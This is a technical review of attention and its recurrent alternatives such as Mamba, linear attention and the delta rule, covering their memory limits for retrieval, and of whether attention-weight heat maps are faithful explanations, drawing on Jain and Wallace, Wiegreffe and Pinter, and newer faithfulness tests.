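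In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, Mamba-2, Transformers and Mamba-Transformer hybrids, each with 150 to 160 million parameters, to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and output the three tokens after it. Larger states helped both Mamba versions, but even with the largest state they did worse than a standard Transformer. The hybrids learned fastest, using about a tenth as much data as the pure Mamba models. Adding one Transformer block after every four Mamba blocks was enough for a large improvement.

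But some of the Transformer's advantage comes from position information. Without it, Transformers needed as much data as the Mamba models. The standard kind of position information also made Transformers worse at handling lengths not seen in training. After training on sequences of up to 100 tokens, Mamba-2 handled longer ones better than the standard Transformer.

### Failures when memory is sufficient

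If storage were the only problem, putting the question before the text should solve it, because the model could ignore anything irrelevant to the question. This worked in small models that Jelassi and colleagues trained for the purpose. With the question first, Mamba handled longer sequences perfectly.

Giving the query before the text works much less well in pretrained language models. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on phone books, naming the person before the phone book began. The larger model's state contains about 59 million numbers across its layers, and a ten-digit phone number needs only about 33 bits, but accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Inserting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

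The explanation seems to be the step size, which controls how strongly Mamba writes a token into its state. Yarden and colleagues recorded the step sizes for the ten digits of the right number in prompts with the extra word, then used them in prompts without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of prompts that had the word. Simply enlarging the step sizes for those digits made the model's accuracy nearly perfect.

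Each layer computes the step size from the token's own vector, so that vector must already indicate that the entry is relevant. Without the extra word, a simple classifier could fully detect relevance from the vectors only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes reflected it several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it stores every key and value and weights them when the query arrives.

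In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) found that a simplified Mamba layer with strong decay can take a very long time to learn to look up labels in the text, even though it has enough memory. In their task, each item usually has the same label, but the text sometimes gives a different one, which the model must then use. During training, the layer first memorizes the usual labels, because little information from earlier positions reaches the output.

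Weak decay avoids this but lets irrelevant items accumulate. If the layer has no decay, its keys are random vectors with $d$ entries and there are $m$ other items in the text, the error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{d/m}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$. With 64 entries per key, this gives an error of 16% with 64 other items and 46% with 6,400, where guessing gives 50%. Interference of this kind can ruin retrieval long before the state runs out of bits. With decay, the layer can handle texts of any length, but only if the relevant item is recent.

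### Softmax attention as an infinite sum of recurrences

Softmax attention is also a recurrence if the state may be infinite. Mongaras and Larson derived this from the power series of the exponential, $e^{q^\top k} = \sum_n (q^\top k)^n / n!$. Each power of a dot product is itself a dot product of longer vectors. For vectors with two entries,

$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2)^2 = (q_1^2,\; q_1 q_2,\; q_2 q_1,\; q_2^2) \cdot (k_1^2,\; k_1 k_2,\; k_2 k_1,\; k_2^2).$$

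With $q = (1, 2)$ and $k = (1, 1)$, the left side is $3^2 = 9$ and the right side is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. Let $q^{\otimes n}$ be the vector of all products of $n$ entries of $q$. The query can then leave the sum, as in linear attention:

$$\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t^\top k_j}\, v_j = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n!}\, H_t^{(n)} q_t^{\otimes n}, \qquad H_t^{(n)} = H_{t-1}^{(n)} + v_t \big(k_t^{\otimes n}\big)^\top .$$

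Each $H^{(n)}$ is the state of a separate recurrence. For keys with $d$ entries, $H^{(n)}$ holds $d^n$ numbers for each entry of the value. $H^{(0)}$ is the plain sum of the values, and $H^{(1)}$ is the state of linear attention. The softmax denominator has the same form, with every value replaced by 1.

Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, which puts attention, state-space models and LSTM variants into one notation. In that notation, exact softmax attention needs an infinite state. Linear attention and Mamba have a fixed number of state entries per channel, and the LSTM variant has only one.

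Linear attention can therefore run as a recurrence with a finite state and give exactly the same outputs, but softmax attention cannot. Cutting off the series gives a finite-state recurrence that only approximates softmax attention and is again subject to the copying limit.

#### The cost of cutting off the series

The approximation works well for scores near zero and badly for large ones, especially large negative ones.

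| Score | Exact exponential | Terms up to the third power | Terms up to the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.667 | 2.718 |
| 5 | 148.4 | 39.3 | 146.4 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −12.3 | 0.864 |

Cutting off the series after the third power gives a position with a score of −5 a large negative weight instead of almost none. Even if the series runs to the tenth power, the weight is more than a hundred times too large. This error matters when a text contains thousands of irrelevant positions.

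Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, reduced the storage by removing duplicates, such as $q_1 q_2$ and $q_2 q_1$. With $P$ terms, keys with $d_K$ entries and values with $d_V$ entries, their state contains

$$(d_V + 1)\binom{d_K + P - 1}{P - 1}$$

numbers, including those for the denominator. In their tests, four terms, up to the third power, reproduced softmax attention to about the precision of 16-bit numbers. The table shows that this cannot hold for large scores.

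With 64 entries per key and value, four terms require about 3.1 million numbers per head, so the state is smaller than an ordinary cache only when the text exceeds about 24,000 positions. With 16 entries, the threshold is about 515 positions. Mongaras and Larson needed terms up to the tenth power to match the training loss of softmax attention. With 64 entries per key, that would require about 718 billion numbers for each entry of the value, even with duplicates removed. *Expanding Attention* (2026) concludes from measurements of the state matrix that removing duplicates gives the smallest possible state for these terms.

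*Free Energy Mixer* (2026) gives a proof that, if the scores are bounded, a recurrence of fixed size can approximate a softmax head equally well at every position, however long the text. This does not contradict the copying limit, because bounded scores also prevent softmax from singling out one position in a very long text, as Mudarisov and colleagues proved. Singling out one position as the text grows requires larger scores, and larger scores require more terms.

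### Recurrent networks that learn linear attention

Zucchet and colleagues show by construction that recurrent networks can also implement linear attention without built-in queries and keys. A compact version of the construction uses the values as keys and adjusts the queries to compensate. The matrix of stored products is then symmetric, so almost half of its entries are duplicates and don't need their own hidden units. For vectors with 64 entries, this reduces the number of units from 4,160 to 2,144.

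The number of parameters is a bigger problem. The three matrices of an attention layer contain $3d^2$ numbers, or 12,288 for vectors with $d = 64$ entries. The gated network needs on the order of $d^4$, or about 17 million. Zucchet and colleagues call their result partly negative for this reason, although the network can be smaller if the attention layer has redundant structure.

Networks trained to imitate an attention layer learned the compact solution only when they had about twice as many units as it requires. In another experiment, a network received twelve pairs of vectors related by an unknown linear rule and had to apply the rule to a new vector, with no attention layer to imitate. One layer of linear attention can do no better on this task than a single step of gradient descent. The trained network had a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best such step, and its output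 formula was almost identical to that of the step.

Networks can therefore learn to implement attention without being explicitly trained to, at least on small problems with random vectors. But good performance on such tasks is not evidence that a network has learned attention. The GRU did best of the architectures Zucchet and colleagues compared on the linear-rule task, even though it cannot implement linear attention.

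### Whether Mamba is more expressive than a Transformer

According to Theorem 2 of Ali and colleagues, one channel of a selective state-space layer can express every function that a single Transformer head can, but a single Transformer layer cannot express every function that a selective layer can. This would make Mamba more powerful than the Transformer, which appears to conflict with the copying results. The proof's conditions resolve most of this conflict.

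The proof treats every query, key and value as a single number, omits the step-size formula that links Mamba's decay to its writing strength, and uses a Transformer head with no position information. To show that Mamba can match the head, it also drops the softmax, on the grounds that softmax normalizes values and isn't meant to add expressive power. With the decay set to 1, Mamba's recurrence then equals linear attention. The proof therefore shows that Mamba can express linear attention, but not that it can express an ordinary Transformer head.

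Dropping the softmax can make attention give the same output for inputs that softmax attention tells apart. Suppose the query, key and value at each position all equal the input. The state in the proof is then the sum of the squared inputs, so it is 25 after the inputs 3 and 4, and also 25 after 0 and 5. If the next input is 1, linear attention outputs 26 in both cases, while softmax attention outputs about 3.6 after 3 and 4, and about 4.9 after 0 and 5. In Mongaras and Larson's experiments, replacing the exponential clearly hurt language models, which is further evidence against treating softmax as only normalization.

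The claim that a Transformer cannot match Mamba relies on the task of counting the current run of ones. The theorem is broader than its proof, which covers only one attention head without position information. A full Transformer layer has several heads followed by a feedforward network.

The copying results concern a different comparison, because Jelassi and colleagues constructed a Transformer that has two layers and uses position information, and the proof covers neither. A Mamba channel that imitates linear attention also has its memory limit.

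### What the name should require

Whether these layers count as self-attention depends on which properties the term requires. The table compares plausible requirements and covers only the part of each layer that combines positions.

| Layer | Weighted sum over positions | Weights depend on the input | Weights compare two positions | Weights are non-negative and sum to one | Every position stays stored |
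|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | Yes, but of contents that depend on earlier outputs | Yes | No | Only with tied gates, approximately | No |
| S4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Linear attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a denominator and non-negative scores | No |
| Mamba | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delta rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

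Defining attention as any weighted sum is too broad, because a moving average would count. Requiring the weights to depend on the input gives roughly the broad definition of Wolf and colleagues, which arguably includes the LSTM cell as well as Mamba.

The case for this definition is mainly practical. Any layer that meets it has a matrix of weights for each text, so researchers can apply tools developed for Transformers. Ali and colleagues did this with methods that combine attention matrices across layers. The definition also fits established usage, because researchers have called linear attention "attention" since at least 2020. Its weakness is that it includes layers that don't weight earlier positions by how well they match the current one. An LSTM cell, for example, cannot single out an earlier word for more weight because it matches the current word.

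Requiring self-attention to compare positions rules this out. Linear attention, Mamba and the delta rule meet the requirement because their weights contain a product of something computed at the reading position and something computed at the earlier one. The requirement preserves the comparison that queries and keys were meant to provide.

Requiring the weights to sum to one is a poor test of whether a layer is attention. Mongaras and Larson kept softmax's exponential but replaced its denominator with a norm on the output, and the training loss hardly changed. It would be odd to say that this change stopped the layer from being attention.

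The strongest argument for a narrow definition is about storage. Softmax attention can retrieve any earlier position with a query that was unpredictable when the position was stored, as copying and phone-book lookup require. Of the layers in the table, only softmax attention can do this at any length. People told that Mamba "is" self-attention may reasonably expect it to share this ability, but it doesn't. But a strict storage requirement would exclude linear attention and Transformer layers that keep only the most recent positions. It would include the LSTM variant of Cheng and colleagues if that network kept all its past states.

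It therefore seems best to call a mechanism "attention" if it compares positions, provided the name also mentions the memory. For example, "causal linear attention with decay and a fixed-size state" accurately describes Mamba-2. "Self-attention" alone fits the broad definition, but it leaves out the fixed-size memory, which is the difference that matters most for retrieval.

Two input histories can leave linear attention with the same memory but produce different heat maps of its weights. In the example with the inputs 3 and 4 or 0 and 5, the state is the same in both cases, so the layer will give the same outputs for any later inputs. But if the next input is 1, the implicit weights on the two earlier positions are 3 and 4 in one case and 0 and 5 in the other.

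## Faithfulness, and agreement with other measures of importance

A heat map of attention weights accurately shows how a layer formed its sum. Most people also take the bright words to be the ones that produced the output. If they are, the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

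Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model chose its answers.

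Part of the 2019 dispute was about whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite authors who define an explanation as a plausible story about a decision, like the reasons people give afterwards for their own actions. Attention weights could meet that standard whatever the model does internally, and only human judges could decide whether they do. Jain and Wallace used no human judges and asked which words were responsible for a prediction, which is a stricter standard.

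### Why faithfulness needs a proxy

Nobody has a list of the words a model used, so a heat map can't be checked against one. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to write such a list would not need an explanation. Asking annotators to mark the important words doesn't help, because they mark the words that ought to matter, and an explanation must also account for the model's wrong outputs. Researchers therefore choose a property that a faithful explanation should have and test whether the heat map has it.

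Tests of heat maps usually assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Language often violates the independence assumption. The effect of "not" in "not good" depends on "good", so a single score per word loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be completely faithful. They would ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input, rather than collect counterexamples.

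### Weight times vector

A position with a large weight can contribute little, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Large contributions can also cancel each other out. Both happen when an attention layer sums these four vectors.

| Position | Weight | Vector | Weight times vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
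| C | 0.2 | (−3, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |

The sum is (0.05, 0.4). A has half the total weight but contributes very little, and the two largest contributions, from B and C, cancel. Nearly all of the output comes from D, the position with the smallest weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring importance by the length of the product, as in the last column. For a Transformer, they multiply the weight by the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this to BERT, a Transformer that reads a whole text at once. Many of BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, which divides passages. An earlier study had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, which is odd if weights show importance. Kobayashi and colleagues found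 that the separator's vectors were short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the products were small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. They suggest that a head puts its weight on the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. Shorter vectors reduce the contribution of common words, and a heat map of the weights would not show this.

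They also extracted word alignments from a German–English translation system. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using weight times vector, compared with 28.4% for an established alignment program. Because people made the reference alignments, the improvement is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

The length of the product still misses cancellation, since it ranks B and C above D. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. B and C leave no trace in the sum, but deleting only one of them would have a large effect. If the other vectors and scores stay the same, removing position $t$ from a softmax-weighted sum $S$ changes it by

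$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(S - h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at that position. Removing B changes the sum from (0.05, 0.4) to about (−0.69, 0.5). Removing A, which contributed almost nothing, changes it to (0, 0.8), because all the other weights double. A large weight on a near-zero vector is therefore not idle. It holds down the contributions of everything else.

### Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment

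Jain and Wallace assumed that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They tested this with an attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions.

The tasks included judging the sentiment of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and of longer IMDB reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection, and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. The models also answered questions about news articles and short artificial stories, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The texts ranged from an average of 8 words in the simplest stories to more than 2,000 in some hospital records.

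They compared the weights with two measures. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is removed. If the probability of a positive review falls from 0.9 to 0.7 without the word "superb", its leave-one-out importance is 0.2.

To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

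$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Rankings with a τ of 0.4 agree on 70% of pairs, and those with a τ of 0.1 agree on 55%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

For contrast, Jain and Wallace trained models with an "averaging" encoder in place of the LSTM. This encoder transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer. Where the table shows two figures, they are for the task's two classes.

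| Task | LSTM, attention and gradient | Averaging encoder, attention and gradient | LSTM, attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| News questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The correlations for the LSTM are weak but mostly not zero. On long documents almost all of them were statistically significant, mainly because those documents contain so many words. With the averaging encoder, the mean correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across all the tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's correlations were weak because its hidden states mix words together.

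Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this result but criticized the paper's other main experiment, which looked for different weights that give the same prediction.

### What the gradient contains

Jain and Wallace computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how the output responds to a word at the weight shown in the heat map. Changing a word normally changes the weights too, and this gradient leaves out the effect of that change on the output.

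It also makes some agreement inevitable for the averaging encoder. Let $e_t$ be the vector of word $t$ and $\theta$ the parameters of the final layer, which computes a score $s$ from the weighted sum. Then

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^\top h_t, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}\right)^{\!\top} \theta .$$

In the averaging encoder, the gradient for word $t$ contains the weight $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In the LSTM, word $t$ also affects the states at other positions, so its gradient is a sum of terms with many different weights. Leave-one-out importance doesn't hold the weights fixed, but for the averaging encoder the deletion formula gives it the factor $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$, which also grows with the weight. The averaging encoder's correlations are therefore high partly because both measures contain a factor that increases with the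 weight. They show what to expect when each weighted vector represents one word, and the LSTM's correlations are much lower.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the full gradient, with nothing held fixed, for a text classifier with one layer of attention and a linear output. For a single head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q .$$

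Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $q$ is the query used for classification and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The left term is the effect of changing the word's value, and it is the only term left if the weights are fixed. The right term is the effect of changing the word's key, which changes the weights. It is zero if the word's value equals the weighted average of all the values, because giving the word more or less weight then leaves that average unchanged.

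Both terms are proportional to $\alpha_t$, so weights and gradients should correlate to some extent in this model. But both terms also include the output layer, and the weights do not, so a word can have a large positive weight and still push the prediction toward "negative".

Lopardo and colleagues did the same for LIME, a widely used method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. A word's score is its coefficient in that linear model. For long texts without repeated words, and again for one head, the score is approximately

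$$\tfrac{3}{2}\; W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha^{\circ}_t v^{\circ}_t\right),$$

where $v^{\circ}_t$ is the placeholder's value at that position and $\alpha^{\circ}_t$ is the weight the position would have if every word were a placeholder. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.3 and the output layer turns its value into −2, so it contributes −0.6. If the placeholder contributes 0.05, LIME gives the word a score of 1.5 × (−0.6 − 0.05), or about −0.98. The heat map shows 0.3. If the output layer turned the value into 0 instead, the heat map would still show 0.3, while LIME's score would be about −0.08. What remains in that case comes entirely from the placeholder, so LIME's scores depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

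They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. The formulas support this for raw weights. But $W_\ell \alpha_t v_t$ is the word's exact contribution to the output of this one-layer model, including its sign, and anyone can compute it from the attention and output layers. The result is therefore evidence against using the weights alone as an explanation, but much weaker evidence against using the weighted sum. The model also has no recurrent network, and the formulas do not apply directly to deeper models.

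### Whether agreement is a fair test

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out importance are not ground truth. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Leaving a word out can produce a text unlike anything in the training data. They replied that attention agreed poorly with both measures, while the two measures agreed much better with each other. On average, the τ between the two measures was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out importance. This is a reasonable reply, but their agreement is not surprising, because both measures track how the output responds to changes in the input.

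Other importance measures agree less well. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five of them, including LIME, on the same type of LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small Transformer. The mean τ was 0.27 between measures and 0.17 between the measures and attention. For DistilBERT, the measures agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). By Jain and Wallace's standard, at most one of the five could be close to faithful. Neely and colleagues concluded that the standard itself is wrong. A model's behavior may allow several equally faithful rankings, and two methods that find different ones will appear to contradict each other.

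*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports similar conflicts for models trained on tabular data, such as credit records, and suggests the conflicts may get worse as models become more complex. That would fit the low figure for DistilBERT.

The results for the LSTM are less favorable to attention. The table gives the range of τ for three of the measures: LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one.

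| Task, LSTM only | Measures with one another | Measures with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, sentences (SST-2) | 0.47 to 0.87 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Sentiment, IMDB reviews | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.32 |

On sentiment tasks, the other importance measures agree quite well with one another and less well with attention, as Jain and Wallace said. The objection that importance measures disagree among themselves is much stronger for Transformers and for tasks with two texts.

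In their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) advised trying several methods and having a person check which explanations fit human intuition. This may be sensible for a particular application, but it tests plausibility, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument cannot show which method is faithful.

#### Noise among unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a text hardly matter. Suppose 5 words in a 100-word text are important, and attention and the gradient both rank those five above the rest and in the same order, but order the other 95 independently. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,465 consist of two unimportant words, and on these the agreements and disagreements cancel out on average. The two measures agree on the remaining 485 pairs, so τ is about 485/4,950, or 0.10. That is roughly the figure for 20 Newsgroups,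 where posts average 115 words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem and gave two reasons to think it was not the main cause. Noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, and the correlation for the averaging encoder, but neither was low. Both reasons have some force but are inconclusive. In the averaging encoder, the weight is a factor in both measures, so the order of even the unimportant words need not be random. Gradients and leave-one-out importance may also order unimportant words similarly for reasons that don't apply to attention. Jain and Wallace accepted that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the top few words, and said that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

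The low agreement between attention weights and other measures on 20 Newsgroups is also weak evidence about models whose performance depends on attention, because the learned weights hardly affect performance on that task. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every hidden state the same weight, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task, where equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, the correlations with the gradient were 0.47 and 0.38. These correlations are still modest, so the general finding does not depend on 20 Newsgroups.

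### Newer tests of faithfulness

Many researchers now test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score when only the words highlighted by the explanation remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

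A small example shows how. Suppose a classifier gives "truly great, superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and shorter versions have these probabilities:

| Highlighted word | Probability with only that word | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| truly | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

"Great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it has more effect on the output by itself. "Truly" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because "superb" can replace "great" but no other word can replace "truly". The two tests can disagree without either being faulty. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when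 they refuse someone credit, which has to state the main reasons.

If that is right, whether attention weights are faithful depends on the test used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree.

Some tests also have technical flaws. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a version of sufficiency in which each word's importance score is the probability of keeping it. A method that gives generally high scores then keeps more of the text and does better for that reason alone. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the test, while attention weights kept 17 and got 0.052.

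Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words. Averaged over five datasets, attention in Llama's last layer then beat random scores on sufficiency, by 0.493 to 0.427. On comprehensiveness it was no better than random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 (higher is better), while several gradient methods reached 0.86 or more. In a Mistral model, attention clearly beat random scores on sufficiency but only slightly on comprehensiveness. In these models, the weights seem to identify words that help support an output, but not reliably the words it depends on.

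Even a fair comparison can involve inputs that the model never encountered in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of changes to the input and training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Under this definition, leave-one-out importance would be a valid standard of comparison for a model trained on texts with missing words, but Jain and Wallace's models were not trained on such texts.

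Another way around the problem is to create cases where the correct explanation is known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models passages with false statements, for example that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. If a model answers "Ankara" when it would otherwise have said "Newport", the model must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that passage. Across five models and four datasets, both attention weights and Integrated Gradients did poorly in most settings. All the methods got worse as the passages got longer. When there were two passages, attention tended to favor the earlier one, and Integrated Gradients the later one.

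The best method in these tests used findings about the models' internal workings, such as which attention head matters most for using the passage. Some attention weights may therefore be informative even when attention as a whole is not, but the tests cover only answers that a model can copy from a passage.

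## Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also made an argument that doesn't rely on another measure of importance. Their classifier gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They swapped in very different weights that emphasized "was", kept the rest of the model fixed, and got 0.01 again. If the first heat map gives the reason for the prediction, so does the second, but the two words can't both be mainly responsible.

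The argument depends on the assumption that an explanation should be unique. If the weights are the reason for a prediction, substantially different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights look like an equally good explanation, and there is no reason to prefer the original ones.

### Measuring the differences

To test this on whole datasets, Jain and Wallace used one measure for predictions and another for weights. The measure for predictions was total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, TVD is the size of the change in either probability, so a move from 0.90 to 0.85 has a TVD of 0.05.

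For weights they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac12\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac12\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two identical sets of weights is 0. Its maximum is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which it reaches when no position has weight in both sets. If two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, swapping them gives a JSD of 0.02, while swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. JSD doesn't account for what the words mean, so moving weight from "terrible" to "awful" counts as much as moving it from "terrible" to "the".

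### Shuffled weights and searched weights

In one test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the hidden states and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original prediction. For the film review, it was 0.006. In every dataset, they found many texts where one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference to the prediction.

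In the other test, they used an optimization to search, for each text, for several sets of weights that differed as much as possible from the original weights and from one another. The prediction had to stay within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers. For many texts, the set that differed most from the original came close to the maximum JSD. The weights were only slightly harder to manipulate in texts where one weight dominated.

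The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and the search mostly found only weights similar to the originals. Results for summaries without diabetes resembled those for the other datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight.

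A made-up example shows why this would affect only one class. Suppose the final layer gives one hidden state in a positive summary a score of 6 and every other state a score of −3. If the first state has a weight of 0.9, the weighted total is 5.1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.99. Shuffling the weights almost certainly moves the 0.9 to another state, and the probability drops to about 0.05. In a negative summary, every state might score −3, and then the probability is about 0.05 whatever the weights are.

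Shuffling also lowers performance far more on some tasks than on others. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured the drop for similar models in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. The translation scores are BLEU, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Learned weights | Shuffled at test time | Equal at test time only | Equal in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
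| Sentiment, sentences (SST) | 83.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Sentiment, IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| News questions (CNN) | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.7 | −29.4 | −10.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention over a single text is merely a gate, and that its weights explain something only when they also depend on a second text or on the translation so far. Part of this contrast comes from how the models are built. The SNLI classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the weights. When the weights are equal, the second sentence has no effect, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The large drops show that the weights carry information the model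 needs, but not that the model relied on the most heavily weighted words.

### When the hidden states are nearly alike

Suppose a classifier reads the review "great film." and produces the hidden states below. The final layer computes a score for each state by doubling its first entry and subtracting its second. The logistic function then turns the weighted average of the scores into the probability that the review is positive.

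| Position | Hidden state | Score | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| film | (1.01, 0.51) | 1.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| . | (0.99, 0.50) | 1.48 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The two sets of weights have a JSD of 0.46, but they give probabilities of 0.817 and 0.815. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest score, so any set of weights would give a probability between 0.815 and 0.819. More generally, the logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so if all the scores lie within 0.04 of one another, every possible set of weights keeps the probability within the search's tolerance of 0.01.

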